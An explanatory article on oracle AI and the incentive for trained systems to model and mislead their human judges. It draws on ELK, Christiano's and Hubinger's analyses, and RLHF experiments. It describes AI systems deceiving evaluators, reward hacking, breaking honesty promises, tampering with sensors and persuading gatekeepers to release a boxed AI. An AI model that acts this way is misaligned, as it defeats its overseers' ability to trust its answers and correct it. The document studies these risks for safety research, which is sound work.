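# Whether oracle systems can avoid modelling the humans who supervise them

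## What an oracle is and what it means to model its supervisors

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that is meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It does not send emails, spend money or run machinery, and the person who asked decides what to do with the answer. A chatbot that only writes text is close to an oracle, but the same model with access to a web browser and a company credit card is not.

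Researchers became interested in oracles as a way to use very capable AI systems without letting them act on their own. One weakness is that if people score an oracle's answers during training, it can earn higher scores by predicting what those people will believe, and a good model of people makes it easier to mislead them. Several proposals try to remove this incentive, including one that trains the oracle to imitate a process with no human in it.

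### Origins of the idea

An oracle is a superintelligence that, in the words of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, "answers human questions, instead of acting autonomously in the world". The name came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. The proposal was already familiar by 2008, when Yudkowsky complained in *Dreams of Friendliness* that someone put it forward "every now and then". Its defenders usually added that such a machine would need no goals.

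Yudkowsky disagreed with that last part. Correct answers make up a tiny fraction of all the outputs a machine could produce, so a machine that reliably finds them must search hard, which means gathering information, choosing methods and perhaps improving its own code. He thought a search that powerful was dangerous whether or not anyone called it a goal. He also rejected a common fix, which was to give the machine the goal of affecting the world only through its answers. A running computer moves electrons and spins disks, and those movements disturb things outside the box, so no physical machine could meet the condition. The definition of an oracle therefore refers to *intended* effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the answers also affect the world by informing what users decide to do. Yudkowsky's argument is informal and concerns a superintelligence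 that already has a goal. It does not settle how a particular way of training would shape a particular system.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first long academic treatment of oracles. It defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", reviews methods of controlling it, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined machine that people can reach only through text messages, and identifies social engineering, meaning talking people into granting it power, as its most dangerous tool. The paper cites a role-play in which Yudkowsky, playing the confined AI, persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out. Five games with a human player are weak evidence, but they do show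 that text alone can be enough to persuade a gatekeeper. The companion paper also argues in favour of oracles on the grounds that rival political and religious groups, which would want different values in an autonomous AI, could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

Because of this history, people often treat "oracle" and "boxed AI" as the same subject, as Arbital's wiki entry *Oracle* observes. They are separate because a box limits what a finished system can do, while training determines what kind of system ends up in the box. Recent work puts more weight on training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a design called Scientist AI, built around a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. They write that earlier work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence,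 whereas they want to train the system inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. *AI Safety* (2026) describes using such a Predictor to supervise other AI systems. For example, when another system proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and explicit safety criteria then determine whether the patch is installed, sent to a human for approval or blocked.

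### Questions, answers and scores

An oracle is trained over many rounds. In each round, the system answers a question, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the many numbers inside the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Eventually the system answers well, at least by the standard of the score. Nobody writes the procedure it uses to produce its answers, and training tends to keep whatever internal procedure scores well.

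An oracle's supervisors are the people who build, train, check or use it. A judge is a supervisor whose rating or answer enters the training signal, for instance by marking an answer out of ten, picking the better of two, or writing an example answer for the system to copy. Because people rate answers slowly, developers often train a second model on a sample of ratings and use it to predict the rest. The people who gave the ratings are still the judges. A grader is a program that scores answers without using people's ratings. It might check a mathematical proof line by line, or compare a temperature forecast with the next day's reading.

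In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest form of training by judges, which is to choose questions that people can reliably answer and train the system on those answers. A system would do well under this training if it honestly reported what it knows, or if it used judge prediction, which means working out what the judge would say and repeating it.

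### Information, use, incentive and manipulation

A human model is information inside a system that lets the system predict what people believe, say, approve or do. To conclude that an oracle with a human model will manipulate us, we would also need to show that it uses this information to choose its answers and that training rewards it for doing so. For example, an oracle might be able to predict which answer an engineer wants to hear about a bridge design, but still answer based only on whether the design is sound.

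The oracle may have learned from an archive of thousands of engineers' letters, so that it could predict quite well how this engineer takes bad news. But it works out its verdict from the loads and the steel, without using the information it has about people, and would give anyone else the same reply.

A different oracle predicts that the engineer knows little about metal fatigue and adds three paragraphs on the subject, so its answer does depend on a model of a human. But suppose that in training, a grader compared only the verdict, sound or unsound, with a physics simulation. The extra paragraphs then never raised the system's score, and it picked up the habit of writing them from the text it first learned language from.

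If a human judge who distrusts slender piers replaces the grader, an oracle that predicts this distrust scores better than one that does not. The oracle then has an incentive to model people, meaning that predicting them improves its score. The oracle can please the judge without deceiving anyone, since the piers may really be too slender.

Manipulation also requires that the oracle's answer be selected for its effect on the judge's beliefs, through a method that would fail if she could see it. For example, an oracle might declare a weak bridge sound and surround the verdict with pages of reassuring calculation, because its model of humans predicts that the judge will then overlook a bad weld.

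The incentive to model humans is a property of how an oracle is scored, not of the oracle itself. It can exist from the first day of training, before the system has any information about people, and a model of humans can remain in the system long after scoring stops. Removing the incentive and withholding the information are therefore separate tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test whether a system's beliefs about its scorer affect what it does. They further trained two copies of one language model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the scorer rewards, then set both copies the same task. If the beliefs have no effect, the copies should behave alike. One test used a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run without safety training.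 The copy trained on documents in which the scorer rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor 87% of the time, against 9% for the copy trained on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's beliefs about the scorer therefore affected its behaviour, and the effect grew with more training. However, the scorer in the documents was an automated process, so the experiment does not show a model learning the habits of an individual human judge.

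Some experimental evidence also suggests that an incentive to manipulate people can lead a system to do so. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites work by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues as evidence that optimising language models for human feedback teaches them to mislead people. The bridge example shows only that such an incentive does not always lead to manipulation.

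Researchers disagree about how far the four claims can be separated in practice. The Scientist AI design depends on separating them. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to know a great deal about people, including how they plan and deceive, and to forecast even the effects of its own answers. They aim to remove its incentive to influence people by making each training update depend on a fixed set of data and prior assumptions, and never on what happens after someone reads an answer. They contrast this with training on human feedback, which in their view explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluators' preferences. They prove a safety bound for the Predictor under stated assumptions, but specify one stage of the design, the labelling of source texts, only as a list of requirements. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, are more wary of the information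 itself. They argue that a system with accurate models of humans is close in design to one that successfully uses those models to manipulate them, so a modest error in building the first kind of system could produce the second. If they are right, it is risky to rely only on removing the incentive.

Replacing the judge with a grader doesn't always remove the incentive either. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that once somebody reads an answer and acts on it, the answer becomes one of the causes of the events it describes. A predictor scored against those events can then lower its error by choosing a self-fulfilling answer. Suppose the oracle forecasts that no lorries will cross a bridge next year. The authorities are alarmed and close the bridge, so no lorries cross, and a program that counts lorries gives the forecast a perfect score. No judge was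 involved, but the oracle could still improve its score by predicting how the authorities would react. One proposed remedy is to score only the answers that nobody reads.

### Counting what a system knows about people

Discussions of human models often rely on mutual information, which is the number of bits you learn about one thing by knowing another. If a friend tosses a fair coin where you can't see it, your uncertainty about the result is one bit. Her report carries that full bit if she tells you the result truthfully, and none if she tells you the result of some other coin. If she misreports at random one time in four, her report carries about 0.19 bits. If she always says the opposite of the result, her report still carries the full bit, because anyone who knows her habit can reverse it.

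In symbols, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about the coin before the report, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left after it. For the friend who errs a quarter of the time, H(X | Y) is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼, or about 0.81 bits, so I(X; Y) is about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

Kumar and Garrabrant apply the measure between a system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them, and between a system's knowledge and human preferences. The measure can mislead when applied to outputs. Suppose half of all bridge designs are sound, and the oracle and the judge are always right. The oracle's answer then carries one full bit about the judge's verdict, even if the oracle has never encountered any trace of humans, because both depend on whether the bridge is sound. A better sign of a human model is the information the answer still carries about the verdict once you know whether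 the bridge is sound. Here there is none, but there would be some if the judge was biased towards arches and the oracle's answers followed that bias. Even that wouldn't prove that the oracle models the judge, because both could have learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

This is also hard to measure. The calculation relies on the fact that the coin could have landed the other way. A comment under Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) points out that "what humans are like" does not vary in this way, and that nobody can repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of humans. Individual judges do differ, so a developer could at least swap one judge for another and see whether the answers change.

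### People in general and the people who give the scores

A system may know about people in general, for example that they tire by the afternoon, trust confident prose and like to hear that they were right. It may also know about a particular judge, for example that she marks down any answer without a diagram. It could have either kind of knowledge without the other. An oracle that learned from the whole internet and was scored only by graders would know a great deal about humanity and perhaps nothing about its own supervisors. An oracle that learned only from physics data and was rated by a single judge could still learn her preference for diagrams from the pattern of its scores, without any idea that she was a person.

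Training mostly rewards a system for modelling its particular judges, since they give the scores. General knowledge of people helps the system guess what an unfamiliar judge will like, and would also help it manipulate a user who never scored anything. Training can reveal what judges approve of, which may differ from what they want. For example, an engineer wants a bridge that stands, but her rating records what she thought of the drawings after an hour. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate them, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. They associate human models with the procedures rather than the preferences.

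Knowledge of the particular judges is also the harder kind to withhold. Christiano thinks that training a system to answer people's questions already gives it enough information to infer how those people see the world, even if the developers hide everything else about humans. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a similar point about use after training, arguing that a capable oracle could deduce a great deal from any question its users asked, and that they would have no way to know how much they had revealed.

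Designers can try to keep an oracle from modelling its supervisors in three ways. They can train it to imitate a procedure that involves no humans, so that there is no judge to predict. They can change when they score answers, so that no score depends on a reader's reaction. Or they can limit what it can learn by keeping information about people out of its data, tasks and surroundings.

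## Why training on human judgements rewards predicting the judge

Developers would need none of these measures if training on people's judgements reliably produced honest answers. Christiano's case for doubting that it does, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, begins with an imagined AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about what is happening in the world. Suppose it infers that executives of two companies have been in talks for a month, so it expects a merger and buys shares. Christiano wants the system to mention the merger and the talks when someone asks. The owner cannot check such an answer, so the developers can only hope that what the system learns from easier questions will carry over to this one.

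Honest answering, which Christiano calls the intended policy, would give the owner what she needs. Judge prediction would give her the conclusion she would have reached from the information she already had, even though the system used the talks to decide what to buy. Christiano calls judge prediction the instrumental policy because it produces good answers only as a means to a good score. Changing the form of the score doesn't remove the problem, since a system can predict a judge's ratings as well as her answers.

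### When the judges make mistakes

If the judge knows the right answer to a question, a system that answers honestly and one that predicts the judge give the same reply, so they get the same score. Their replies differ on questions the judge gets wrong.

Suppose judges label 1,000 questions and are predictably wrong on 50. One of the 50 might be the example from Christiano's *A problem and three ideas*, in which someone counting the chairs in a room glances around and misses one that is hidden from view. People who later study a video of the room miss it too, so the wrong label stays in the training data. A system that knows the correct answers and gives them honestly will match 950 labels and be penalised on the other 50, while a system that predicts the judges' answers will match all 1,000.

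The argument depends on the mistakes being predictable. If the 50 errors were random, nobody could predict which labels would be wrong, so the best guess about each label would still be the true answer. Both policies would then match 950 of the labels.

Fifty errors in 1,000 can matter even if honest answering is the simpler policy and training tends to favour simple policies, because the disadvantage of honest answering grows with every question. Suppose all the questions have yes-or-no answers, and honest answering takes 10,000 fewer bits to specify than judge prediction. If one label in twenty is wrong, honest answering leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about each label, by the same calculation as for the coin, while perfect judge prediction leaves none. After about 35,000 questions, that uncertainty adds up to 10,000 bits, which cancels the advantage of being simpler. Christiano makes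 the general point that even a small advantage in matching the labels will dominate in a large enough dataset.

Developers can try to reduce the errors or limit their effect. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest penalising an answer only when a judge is confident that some alternative is better. This rule also accepts any correct wording, so the system doesn't have to reproduce the judge's own words. A commenter on Christiano's original post pointed out that reproducing them would require a fairly good understanding of how she thinks, because a question usually has many correct answers in different words.

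They also suggest training a second AI to point out how a judge might be mistaken, so that she gives no verdict instead of a wrong one. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest system, they think the rate of remaining errors would have to be well below one in 10,000. However, a wrong label does not push the system towards predicting the judge if the system makes the same mistake, as it would if it had no idea that the hidden chair exists. Developers therefore need labels without any errors that the system could recognise, which is easier than making every label perfect.

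### When every label is right

If the developers find the 50 bad labels and remove them, honest answering and judge prediction both match all 950 that remain. Because the two policies then score the same, the outcome depends on which is easier for training to find.

Christiano describes two ways in which predicting the judge could turn out to be easier to learn than answering honestly. He still takes seriously the hope that systems will learn honesty. He reports that many of the machine learning researchers he has talked to who are optimistic about alignment expect sufficiently capable systems to generalise towards honesty, given some suitable training strategy. This expectation is natural, since "say what you know" sounds simpler than "work out what a person would say".

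One reason training favours predicting the judge is that the system may already have a model of humans. An AI that trades shares, for example, has to predict what buyers, sellers and executives will do, and a good model of these people includes how they use language. The system can reuse this model to predict what the judge would write, whereas answering honestly requires extra machinery to translate its internal picture of the world into English.

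Christiano illustrates the difference with invented figures. Suppose the system's world model, everything it has learned about how the world works, takes a trillion bits to specify. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits for translation, while predicting the judge takes only another 1,000. Both policies need the world model, so predicting the judge is simpler by 9,000 bits.

To try to cancel this advantage, he proposes building a system with two outputs, the honest answer and the predicted human answer, and fixing both outputs before filling in what the system knows about people. The developers then require the outputs to agree on a set of questions with correct labels. Most conceivable models of humans would fail this test, because the imagined humans would use words wrongly. The honest output therefore helps determine the human model, which in the ideal case saves the 10,000 bits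 used for translation. The total is then a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for judge prediction alone.

Even if the proposal works, it only produces another tie. Christiano adds a step to favour honesty, which uses a more elaborate labelling process to catch the mistakes of a simple one, but he calls the assumptions behind it "somewhat-heroic". He also considered hiding information about humans from the system, but concluded that this would be hard in practice.

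### Hubinger's two programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the proposal with Christiano, stated the problem more precisely in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He compares two programs that are identical except for their last step. Each takes in some data x about the world, builds a world model W(x), and deduces a list of statements D(W(x)) from it. Each then uses the list to answer a question q:

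- honest answering: f⁺(q, D(W(x)))
- judge prediction: f⁻(q, D(W(x)))

The function f⁺ translates the question into the program's internal language, finds the answer among the deduced statements, and translates that answer back. If the question is whether a bridge is sound, f⁺ has to capture what "bridge" and "sound" mean. But f⁻ can treat the question as a meaningless string of letters. It searches the deduced statements for one of the form "when asked this, the human answers yes", and outputs "yes".

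Hubinger assumes that both programs match every label and asks which is simpler. Taken alone, f⁺ is longer, because it must contain a dictionary for the whole of natural language. But the world model already describes people who speak that language, so f⁺ might be able to reuse the dictionary from there. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra bits f⁺ needs once the world model is in place.

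His answer is "maybe". He thinks it very plausible that f⁺ could recover all the bits it needs from the world model, in which case judge prediction would have no advantage. He also describes two situations where it would keep one. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, it may contain no dictionary that f⁺ can easily read. Alternatively, the world model may contain a complete account of how people reason in words, including their biases. The simplest way for f⁺ to borrow the dictionary would then be to copy the biases too, so the supposedly honest program would repeat human mistakes.

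Hubinger also found several ways to defeat Christiano's proposal. In one version, the two outputs must agree on every possible input, except where the modelled human could not be expected to understand the question. Hubinger points out that the easiest way to meet this condition is to model a human who understands nothing, so that the outputs never have to agree. He considers this problem "basically fatal" to that version.

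### Translating by way of what people would see

Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes how a system could also end up predicting its judges without any earlier reason to model people. Suppose the system represents the world as a mass of tiny moving parts, with no category for trees, while its judges think in terms of whole objects. To answer "How many trees are in the garden?" honestly, the system must translate its description of the garden into theirs, and this translation could be very complicated.

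There is a way to avoid learning the map. The system can use its own world model to predict what a camera in the garden would show, and then work out what a person would believe after watching the video. In Christiano's notation, ω is the video, s is a possible state of the world as the human describes it, and O(s) is what she would expect to see in that state. P(s | O(s) = ω) is then the probability she gives to each state after watching the video. Primes mark the same quantities for the system, and c is the map from its states to hers:

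- HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))
- IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The top line represents predicting an idealised judge, who draws the best conclusions she can from the video. This requires the human's beliefs and expectations, P and O, but not c. The bottom line represents answering honestly, which requires c. If c takes more bits to specify than P and O do, predicting the judge is simpler.

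The two formulas give different answers when the video is misleading. Suppose that in one case a cat is in the room, and in the other someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The system's world model distinguishes the two cases, and c preserves the distinction. But the videos are identical, so a system that bases its answer on the video will report a cat both times.

So an oracle could develop a human model just because it is an easy way to answer in human terms. Christiano is cautious about how likely this is. He does not think human minds really work as the formulas assume, calls his comparison of the two complexities "kind of shaky", and acknowledges that c may be simple.

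### The diamond in the vault

Most later discussion of the problem uses an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center by Christiano and colleagues. The report centres on an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

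Some of these sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve of them because the video would look fine. But if the AI correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the tampering must appear somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". They train it on simple cases in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything.

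Training could produce a direct translator, which converts what the AI has worked out into human terms and so answers honestly. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the planned actions would believe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, illustrates the difference with two cases that have identical videos, one in which the diamond is on the pedestal and one in which it is gone. The human simulator answers "yes" both times, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second.

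The human simulator copies any mistakes made by the people who label the training cases, so it scores higher than the other reporter unless every label is correct, in which case the two tie. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report trying to break this tie, and they test each idea by looking for a plausible situation in which it would fail.

One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get some of these answers wrong. But a reporter could match the labels by simulating a more thorough watcher, who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants could improve the labels by teaching people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues think bringing people up to the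 vault AI's level might take far more computing power than training the vault AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalising complicated reporters, which could favour honesty in a small system but judge prediction in a large one. A human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person sees the world, but that model stays the same size however capable the vault AI becomes. The direct translator has to convert the AI's own picture of the world, and may have to grow with it.

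*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a penalty on computing time somewhat more promising. A direct translator can reuse conclusions the AI has already reached, while a human simulator has to work through the human's beliefs afresh. The report could neither show that this saving would be large enough nor rule it out.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, because they want a strategy that would work for an AI of any ability. Their report therefore gives reasons to think that training on human labels does not guarantee honesty, but it does not estimate how often real training would produce a human simulator.

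### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second model trained on people's ratings usually scores the first model's outputs. Earlier studies of misleading models had often induced the behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people, but this study gave no such encouragement.

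They used two tasks whose answers they could check. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. The models dated from 2023 and were small, with about seven billion adjustable numbers each.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings of code for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They designed this reward to imitate people in a pilot study, who had checked programs by running a few simple tests.

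They then hired 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and ten computing and engineering students to evaluate the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table gives the results, with changes in approval in percentage points.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
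|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points, while approval rose by 9.4. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase there comes from how the models presented their wrong answers.

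The evaluators tried as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions from both models, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after RLHF, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models became more accurate, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, was responsible.

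On the reading task, the models learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, a model supported its answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. On the programming task, the models wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. One program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

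Evaluators of the reading task also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete confidence. This counts against the proposal to penalise an answer only when a judge is sure, because training can make judges sure of false answers. However, the evaluators had limited time, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more expert judges would have been harder to mislead.

### What the experiment leaves open about human models

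The results fit Christiano's prediction that training on human judgements can reward wrong answers that please the judge, but they do not show that the models pleased judges by predicting their judgements. A model could learn to produce invented statistics or tangled code because they tend to score well, without any internal representation of what an evaluator believes. Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict the tests people would write, but its training reward came from a grader that ran two fixed tests per problem, so it could have learned to pass simple tests without learning anything about who writes them.

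The experiment also doesn't show whether the models knew their answers were wrong. Christiano's argument concerns a system that knows the truth and reports something else. A small model that misreads a passage and defends its reading persuasively has misled the evaluator, but it may not have known the correct answer.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a model predicts its scorer, because the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the scorer, and a habit that ignores the scorer would not have changed in this way. But the scorer was not a person, so it is still unknown whether models trained on human ratings form such beliefs about the people who rate them.

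Another approach is to look inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes training a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to find patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's answer is false. Such a probe could help show whether a model that gave a false answer had represented the true one internally. Checking whether the model had also predicted the judge would require a separate search for information about the judge's beliefs.

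Wen and colleagues tested a probe on the programming model they had trained with RLHF, and the probe did little better than guessing. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. The RLHF model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong, or it may have had one in a form the probe could not detect.

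## Why a human model makes answers harder to trust

If developers cannot tell from a system's internal activity whether it believes its own answers, they have to judge it by the answers themselves. In 2019, Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that this kind of checking becomes less reliable when the system has a human model. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and they listed some versions of oracles among the designs that might work without human models.

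### Auditing a transit system

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. The engineers are not certain that the AGI is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data from an invented city. They then test it on stranger invented cities. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking network, with arguments and measurements to support it. The engineers must now decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

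Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the transit plans more readily if the AGI had produced them without a human model. Such an AGI knows about transit but not about engineers, so if its plan looks good, the most likely reason is that it is good. An AGI with a human model can also win approval by using what it knows about what engineers look for and what they miss. Its plans would probably still be good in many ways, but where a good plan differs from a pleasing one, the engineers' approval would favour the pleasing one. The engineers could discover the difference with an independent measure of quality, such as a year of real passenger journeys, but they have no such measure when they decide.

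People also want not to be fooled, so a system that understood human preferences well enough might respect that preference. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that the engineers would then rely heavily on the system having learned this preference correctly. If it had not, the engineers should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad plan that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

They compare the problem to teaching to the test. A student's exam mark is a fairly good measure of what she knows if she has studied the subject. If she has studied only past papers, it measures how good she is at passing exams, and the higher it gets, the less reliably it measures her knowledge. The engineers' review is like the exam, and a human model is like a stack of past papers.

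### The audit in numbers

Suppose the engineers review 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good, and they approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 90 good designs and 90 bad ones, so half of the approved designs are good. But if a system shapes its bad designs to please the engineers, and 60% of them pass, the engineers approve 540 bad designs along with the same 90 good ones. Only about 14% of the approved designs are then good.

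| Bad designs that pass | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Share of approved designs that are good | What a verdict reveals about quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 14% | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% | 0 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information between the engineers' verdict and the quality of the design. In the bottom row, good and bad designs pass equally often, so approval provides no information about quality, and the share of good designs among approved designs is the same as it was before the review. The engineers are equally careful in all three rows, and only the bad designs differ. A review process with an excellent record on one system's designs could therefore fail on another's.

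A system that understands people might also produce more good designs, especially for something people ride in. If 60% of bad designs pass, 400 of every 1,000 designs would have to be good, up from 100, for half of the approved designs to be good again.

The engineers could ask a second panel to review everything the first panel approved. In the case where 10% of bad designs pass, a second panel whose mistakes are independent of the first panel's would approve 81 of the 90 good designs and only 9 of the 90 bad ones. This would raise the share of good designs to 90%. But if the system has learned what engineers in general overlook, a bad design that gets past one panel will probably get past the other.

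### Whether systems really shape their answers to please

The fall from 50% to 14% assumes that the system shapes its designs to win approval. An oracle that ignored its human model would belong in the top row of the table. An oracle without a human model could still belong in the second row if training on ratings had given it habits that engineers happen to like.

A human model can make an oracle's answers harder to trust even if the oracle never uses it, because the engineers usually can't tell whether it does. Suppose they think there is a one in ten chance that the system shapes its bad designs to please them. They should then expect to approve, on average, 135 bad designs along with the 90 good ones, so their confidence in an approved design should fall from 50% to 40%. If they think the chance is one in two, their confidence should fall to 22%.

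The experiment by Wen and colleagues seemed to measure the effect directly, because the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted corresponds to the share of bad designs that pass. Evaluators accepted a larger share of wrong answers after RLHF. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a comparison model only for correct answers, not for better explanations. Evaluators generally found its explanations unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure.

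However, these results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still consider it clearly true, in theory and in practice, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But their review leaves the size of the effect uncertain, so the 60% in the transit example is only an illustration.

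Research on persuasion offers some separate evidence that an answer can please people without being right. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factors that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. In one study, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% with this prompt and 70% without it. The models were instructed or trained to persuade, though, so the results do not show that a system would learn the same behaviour from ratings alone.

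People may also find it harder to judge an AI's arguments than a person's. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human advisers with language models and found that true claims had the clearest advantage over false ones when the adviser was human. A helpful track record made the language models more persuasive, but not the human advisers. This could matter in the transit example, where the sensible plans for invented cities give the AGI a good track record before the engineers see its plan for the real city.

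### Rejecting bad versions

Removing the human model does not make the audit fully independent. If the engineers find a flaw in a plan the AGI produces in the sandbox, they will reject the plan, change the system and try again. This removes only the flaws they notice, so after many rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, because people select among versions of the system from outside. They worry more about in-loop optimisation, where the system itself uses a human model to find answers that people will approve, because that selection is stronger and happens more often.

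*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) supports this distinction with a calculation. Suppose developers pick training ideas at random from a list, and only 10% of the resulting systems are aligned, meaning that they have the aims the developers intended. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. If they discard each system that fails and try another idea, the first system to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, by the same arithmetic as in the transit example. But if they include the test in training, and a misaligned system needs only a tiny change to pass it, MacDermott expects the chance to be about 10%, because training would mostly turn misaligned systems that fail into misaligned systems that pass.

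He illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first person who can do so does speak French. Bob advertises the prize and the test phrase on a poster, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money whether or not he speaks French.

If developers chose the next version at random, repeated rejection wouldn't weaken the test. But real developers study why the last version failed and design the next one accordingly, which moves them some way towards Bob's position. MacDermott accepts that developers use earlier test scores in this way, but reports that in ordinary machine learning this causes far less trouble than training on the test.

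The benefit also depends on how many of the systems are aligned to begin with. If 1% are aligned, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter adds that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying more of them would help little. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect signs of alignment. Some of these are more useful in training and others are better kept for testing, and the choice affects how well developers can measure alignment afterwards. This gives the transit engineers a reason to keep some of their checks out of the rating process.

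### Bugs, threats and simulated people

*Thoughts on Human Models* raises four other concerns. One is that mistakes in building a system could lead it to use its knowledge of people against them. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, and a bug changes that dependence in ways its developers did not intend. As a toy example, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong in a system's objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then try to fail at them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would pursue whatever people want least. Because developers may build something slightly different from what they intended, all the designs close to the intended one need to be safe too.

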